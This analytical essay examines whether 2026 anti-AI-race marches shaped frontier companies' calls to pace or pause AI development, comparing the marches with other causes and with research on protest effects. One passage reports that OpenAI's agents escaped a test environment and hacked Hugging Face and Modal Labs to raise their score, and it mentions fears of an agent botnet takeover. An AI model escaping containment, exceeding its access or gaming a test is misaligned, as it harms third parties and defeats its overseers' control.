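Opposition to AI became broader and better organized during 2026, but Stop the AI Race's marches did not grow steadily. The group's highest turnout came in July, before most of the year's alarming news.

### What the companies said

The companies' public positions changed much more than the size of the crowds did. On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, and warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions were ready for. It also said that Anthropic "expected" to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did so too.

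The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on July 28. A copy of the signatory list saved that day shows 1,134 people, nearly a quarter of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

Nate Soares, who had spoken at the Stop the AI Race march, thought that asking the government only to prepare was too timid. In remarks reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he said that a bridge would be closed at once if experts disagreed this badly about its safety. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky was more suspicious. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. His objection is fair for Amodei's signature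 but weak for most of the others, because junior researchers can quit but have no power to pause a company.

In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Within six months, all three executives whom the marchers had questioned in March had come out in favor of some kind of slowdown.

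None of them had agreed to the marchers' demand. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his three-step plan, each company first gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise be an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

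That step still matters for the campaign, because Stop the AI Race had never specified what its independent auditors could inspect. Evaluators who work inside a company and can inspect training as well as finished models could plausibly fill that gap. By November Anthropic had begun working with some, and so had started to develop a way to check a conditional pause, but it had not promised to take part in one.

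Amodei (2026) then came close to rejecting the demand outright in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The first has little force against a conditional pause, which would not start until Chinese companies had stopped too. The other two do count against it, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. "Undesirable" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that having the option to pause would be good for the world, though perhaps Amodei wants the option and hopes never to use it.

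He still proposed that Congress legislate a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the danger Trazzi stresses most. So the two now agree about much of the problem but disagree about the remedy.

OpenAI's proposal in November was in some ways closer to a conditional pause. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Pachocki wanted shared limits based on a measure called perplexity. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on all frontier companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a company would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in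 Control* (Faisal, 2026).

If every company signed up and then reached the limit, all of them would have to stop making their models more capable until they could show that continuing was safe. In practice, that would be a conditional pause, and it would be better specified than Trazzi's, which doesn't define when work could resume. But OpenAI did not promise to stop if the others did. The level of the first limit also matters, since companies could race at full speed until they reached it.

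Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To calculate perplexity, researchers average the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next, then take the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a guess among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a number that no company's model may go below without proven safeguards.

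Such a limit would leave a large gap, because companies also improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. This can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while building a more dangerous model.

Even so, the proposal was a big change from March, when the companies had not publicly answered the marchers. By the end of November, OpenAI was asking its rivals to agree on limits, and its chief scientist had suggested a way to measure them.

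| Statement | What would slow down | When | Why it is not the conditional pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 4 | Anthropic's frontier development | If rivals verifiably slow or stop, and systems exist to check | It "expects" to do this but does not promise |
| Employees, July 28 | Nothing yet | If governments later decide to act | It is a request for tools |
| Amodei, September 12 | The rate of progress | After companies and governments coordinate | Training would continue |
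| OpenAI, November 30 | Development beyond an agreed limit | When a model reaches the limit without adequate safeguards | No limit is set, and OpenAI has not promised to stop if others do |

Anthropic's June statement comes closest in wording. The post *You should come to The AI Protest* accurately told employees that their companies had "gestured at this in principle" but had not committed, which was still true in December.

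There is also reason to discount the statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A company that opposes audits makes a pause harder to verify, even if its chief executive expresses support for one.

### What else could have caused the change

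Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, neither of which was protest. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second reason was an incident OpenAI disclosed on July 21, in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on the test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

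He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so he didn't see how anyone would have used the extra time. By this account, he changed his mind because the models improved.

His explanation isn't conclusive, since an executive might not admit to giving in to protesters. But the timing supports it, because the employees published their statement a week after the disclosure about Hugging Face. Altman also told reporters that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, which no protest had achieved.

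Anthropic issued its June 4 statement almost seven weeks before the incident, so the incident can't explain it. Gains in capability might explain it. In April Anthropic had revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and by June Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. The march took place eleven weeks before the statement and could have influenced it, but the timing is hardly evidence that it did, because a great deal else happened in between.

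Pressure from employees differs from the other explanations because the protesters were trying to create it. Coxon's resignation on September 8 got enormous attention. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him publicly and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Amodei's essay appeared four days later. If the protests had helped persuade people like Coxon and Hubinger to speak out, the campaign could claim some credit for what their employers said next.

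There is little sign so far that the protests influenced employees at the AI companies. Mowshowitz reprints comments from nine employees who signed the July statement. They wrote about the speed of progress, competition and the difficulty of preparing in time, and none mentioned a protest. Coxon attended a protest in November, but he had already resigned.

The share of employees who signed at each company doesn't follow the pattern of the protests either. Mowshowitz cites a count that Andrew Trask made the evening the statement came out, using staff numbers from LinkedIn.

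| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share | Protests there by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Reichstadter's fast, both marches |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Stop AI's blockades, both marches |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | The London fasts, the July march |

Existing attitudes inside each company explain the differences in the share of employees who signed better than the protests do. Anthropic had the longest fast and the highest share, but it had always hired people who worry about AI, and its chief executive had signed, so its employees took less of a risk by joining him. Google DeepMind had two people fasting outside for part of September 2025 and still had the lowest share of the three. The marchers also visited xAI in March, but Mowshowitz noted that it was the one company conspicuously missing from the list.

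Politicians were also pressing the companies. In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The companies had more reason to listen to these lawmakers than to a few hundred marchers, because the lawmakers could write further laws. The Trump administration took the opposite position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month, "We can't pause," because China wouldn't.

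Some critics suspected that the leading companies wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Karpf, who didn't want the industry to police itself, accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A commercial motive might explain why executives favored a slowdown they would help design, but it doesn't explain why some employees signed anonymously and got no public credit.

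At least once, the companies clearly influenced the protesters. Stop the AI Race called its September march in response to what Amodei and Altman had said, and Irreplaceable filled its walkout page with quotations from Amodei, Altman, Hubinger and Coxon. So when protests and company statements increase together, the protests may not have come first.

Better evidence of the campaign's influence could still emerge. The most convincing would be emails or meeting notes, perhaps released in a lawsuit, showing that executives discussed the protests before an announcement. Employees could also say that a conversation with a protester led them to sign or resign, ideally supported by messages from the time. Memories alone would be less reliable, because people like to think that protests they admire made a difference. A company adopting an unusual feature of the campaign's demand would also be evidence.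 Support for pausing if everyone else does would not be enough, since Hassabis had held a version of that view since at least 2023.

For now, the statements of 2026 are roughly what one would expect without the marches. The campaign may have given executives and employees a clear question to consider, but there is much stronger evidence for other causes of the statements.

### Whether marches work

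It is hard to measure what a march achieves, because people march more when opinion is already moving their way. Some researchers get around this by using rain, which keeps people at home but has no obvious effect of its own on how they vote a year later.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) applied this idea to the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on April 15, 2009. An estimated 440,000 to 810,000 people took part. The paper compared counties where it rained that day with counties that had been just as likely to get rain but stayed dry. The dry counties had bigger rallies. They later had stronger local Tea Party groups, more conservative opinions and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and their representatives in Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester added well over one Republican vote.

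In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent, Black-led civil rights protests from 1960 to 1972 raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. These protests also influenced news coverage and what members of Congress talked about, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters.

More recent movements look much less effective. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) studied 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on issues including guns, immigration and the environment. It tracked surveys, Google searches and Twitter posts before and after each wave began, and compared places with more and less protest. The protests caused a lot of activity online, but only the Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd changed political attitudes and votes. For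 the others, the estimated effects were close to zero, with narrow margins of error.

These findings are compatible. The Tea Party rallies launched a movement whose local groups kept working until the next election, whereas many recent protests drew a crowd but produced less lasting organization. The samples also differ, since people tend to study the civil rights movement because it succeeded, while Gethin and Pons included movements that most people have forgotten. Their result is therefore probably the better guide to a typical protest.

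All of these movements were much larger than Stop the AI Race. If each of 300 marchers in July had, generously, brought in ten votes for a candidate who favored a pause, that would have been 3,000 votes in a city of about 800,000 people. The executives were not running for office. A march of this size has no realistic chance of changing national opinion directly. It would have to influence particular people, such as journalists, employees or local politicians.

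In an experiment reported in *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017), Belgian elected officials watched television news reports about a demonstration. The reports varied in how many protesters there were, how united they seemed, how committed they were and how respectably they behaved. The reports affected how important the officials thought the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do, with the number of protesters and their unity mattering most.

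Stop the AI Race has never drawn large crowds. In March it was united, because groups that disagreed about almost everything else had come to ask one question. It gave up some of that unity in October, when its speaker stood among signs about water and elections. Joining a coalition may well be the only way to draw large crowds, but an official watching these two dozen people would have had trouble telling what they wanted.

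*Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (King and Soule, 2007) examined how the share prices of American corporations changed after protests against them between 1962 and 1990. Investors reacted more when a protest got more coverage and when it concerned groups the company depended on, such as workers or customers. Trazzi's attention to employees is consistent with this finding. But Anthropic had no publicly traded shares until the day of the November protest, when its shares rose.

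### The attack on Altman's home

The campaign also faced a possible setback on April 10, 2026, three weeks after the first march, when someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. Police accused Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, who allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Goldman reported that PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member of either group.

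He had used both groups' online forums, though. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its chat server over two years and that none contained an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." On Stop AI's forum he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting there several months before the attack.

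Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blamed the groups' message. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had never advocated violence, but argued that young, anxious followers "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric." Weiss-Blatt saw the lockdown at OpenAI over Sam Kirchner five months earlier as a warning.

Elmore replied that PauseAI had always prohibited violence, that it vetted its volunteers, and that Moreno-Gama had never had a role there. Elmore was traveling to Washington at the time to prepare for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and felt smeared by the connection. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI thought the attack made nonviolent organizing more important, because it gave people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned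 against conflating groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment.

Weiss-Blatt has a point about the psychology, because someone who believes that a few identifiable people will soon kill everyone has a motive for violence that someone worried about copyright doesn't have. But very many people have heard this message and almost none have attacked anyone, so it can be at most a small part of the explanation. The message also no longer comes mainly from the protesters. Anthropic's own head of alignment science says that AI could well kill all humans within ten years, so a frightened 20-year-old could hear it without any contact with PauseAI.

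The groups can control how they talk about the people who run AI companies and how they treat members who are losing hope, and their records here differ. Trazzi asked executives for a promise they could reasonably make, whereas a Stop AI protester once called a speaker a murderer to his face. Stop AI's rule against discussing violence was clearly right, but it had a drawback in this case, because once Moreno-Gama went quiet, nobody on the forum had much chance of noticing what he was planning or talking him out of it.

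Violence can also damage a cause. Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans, probably enough to decide the presidential election. Those were riots in many cities, so one man's alleged attack should matter far less. The alleged attack didn't visibly hold back Stop the AI Race, which drew a bigger crowd in July than in March. Three months after the attack, Altman himself told reporters that AI development needed to be paced.
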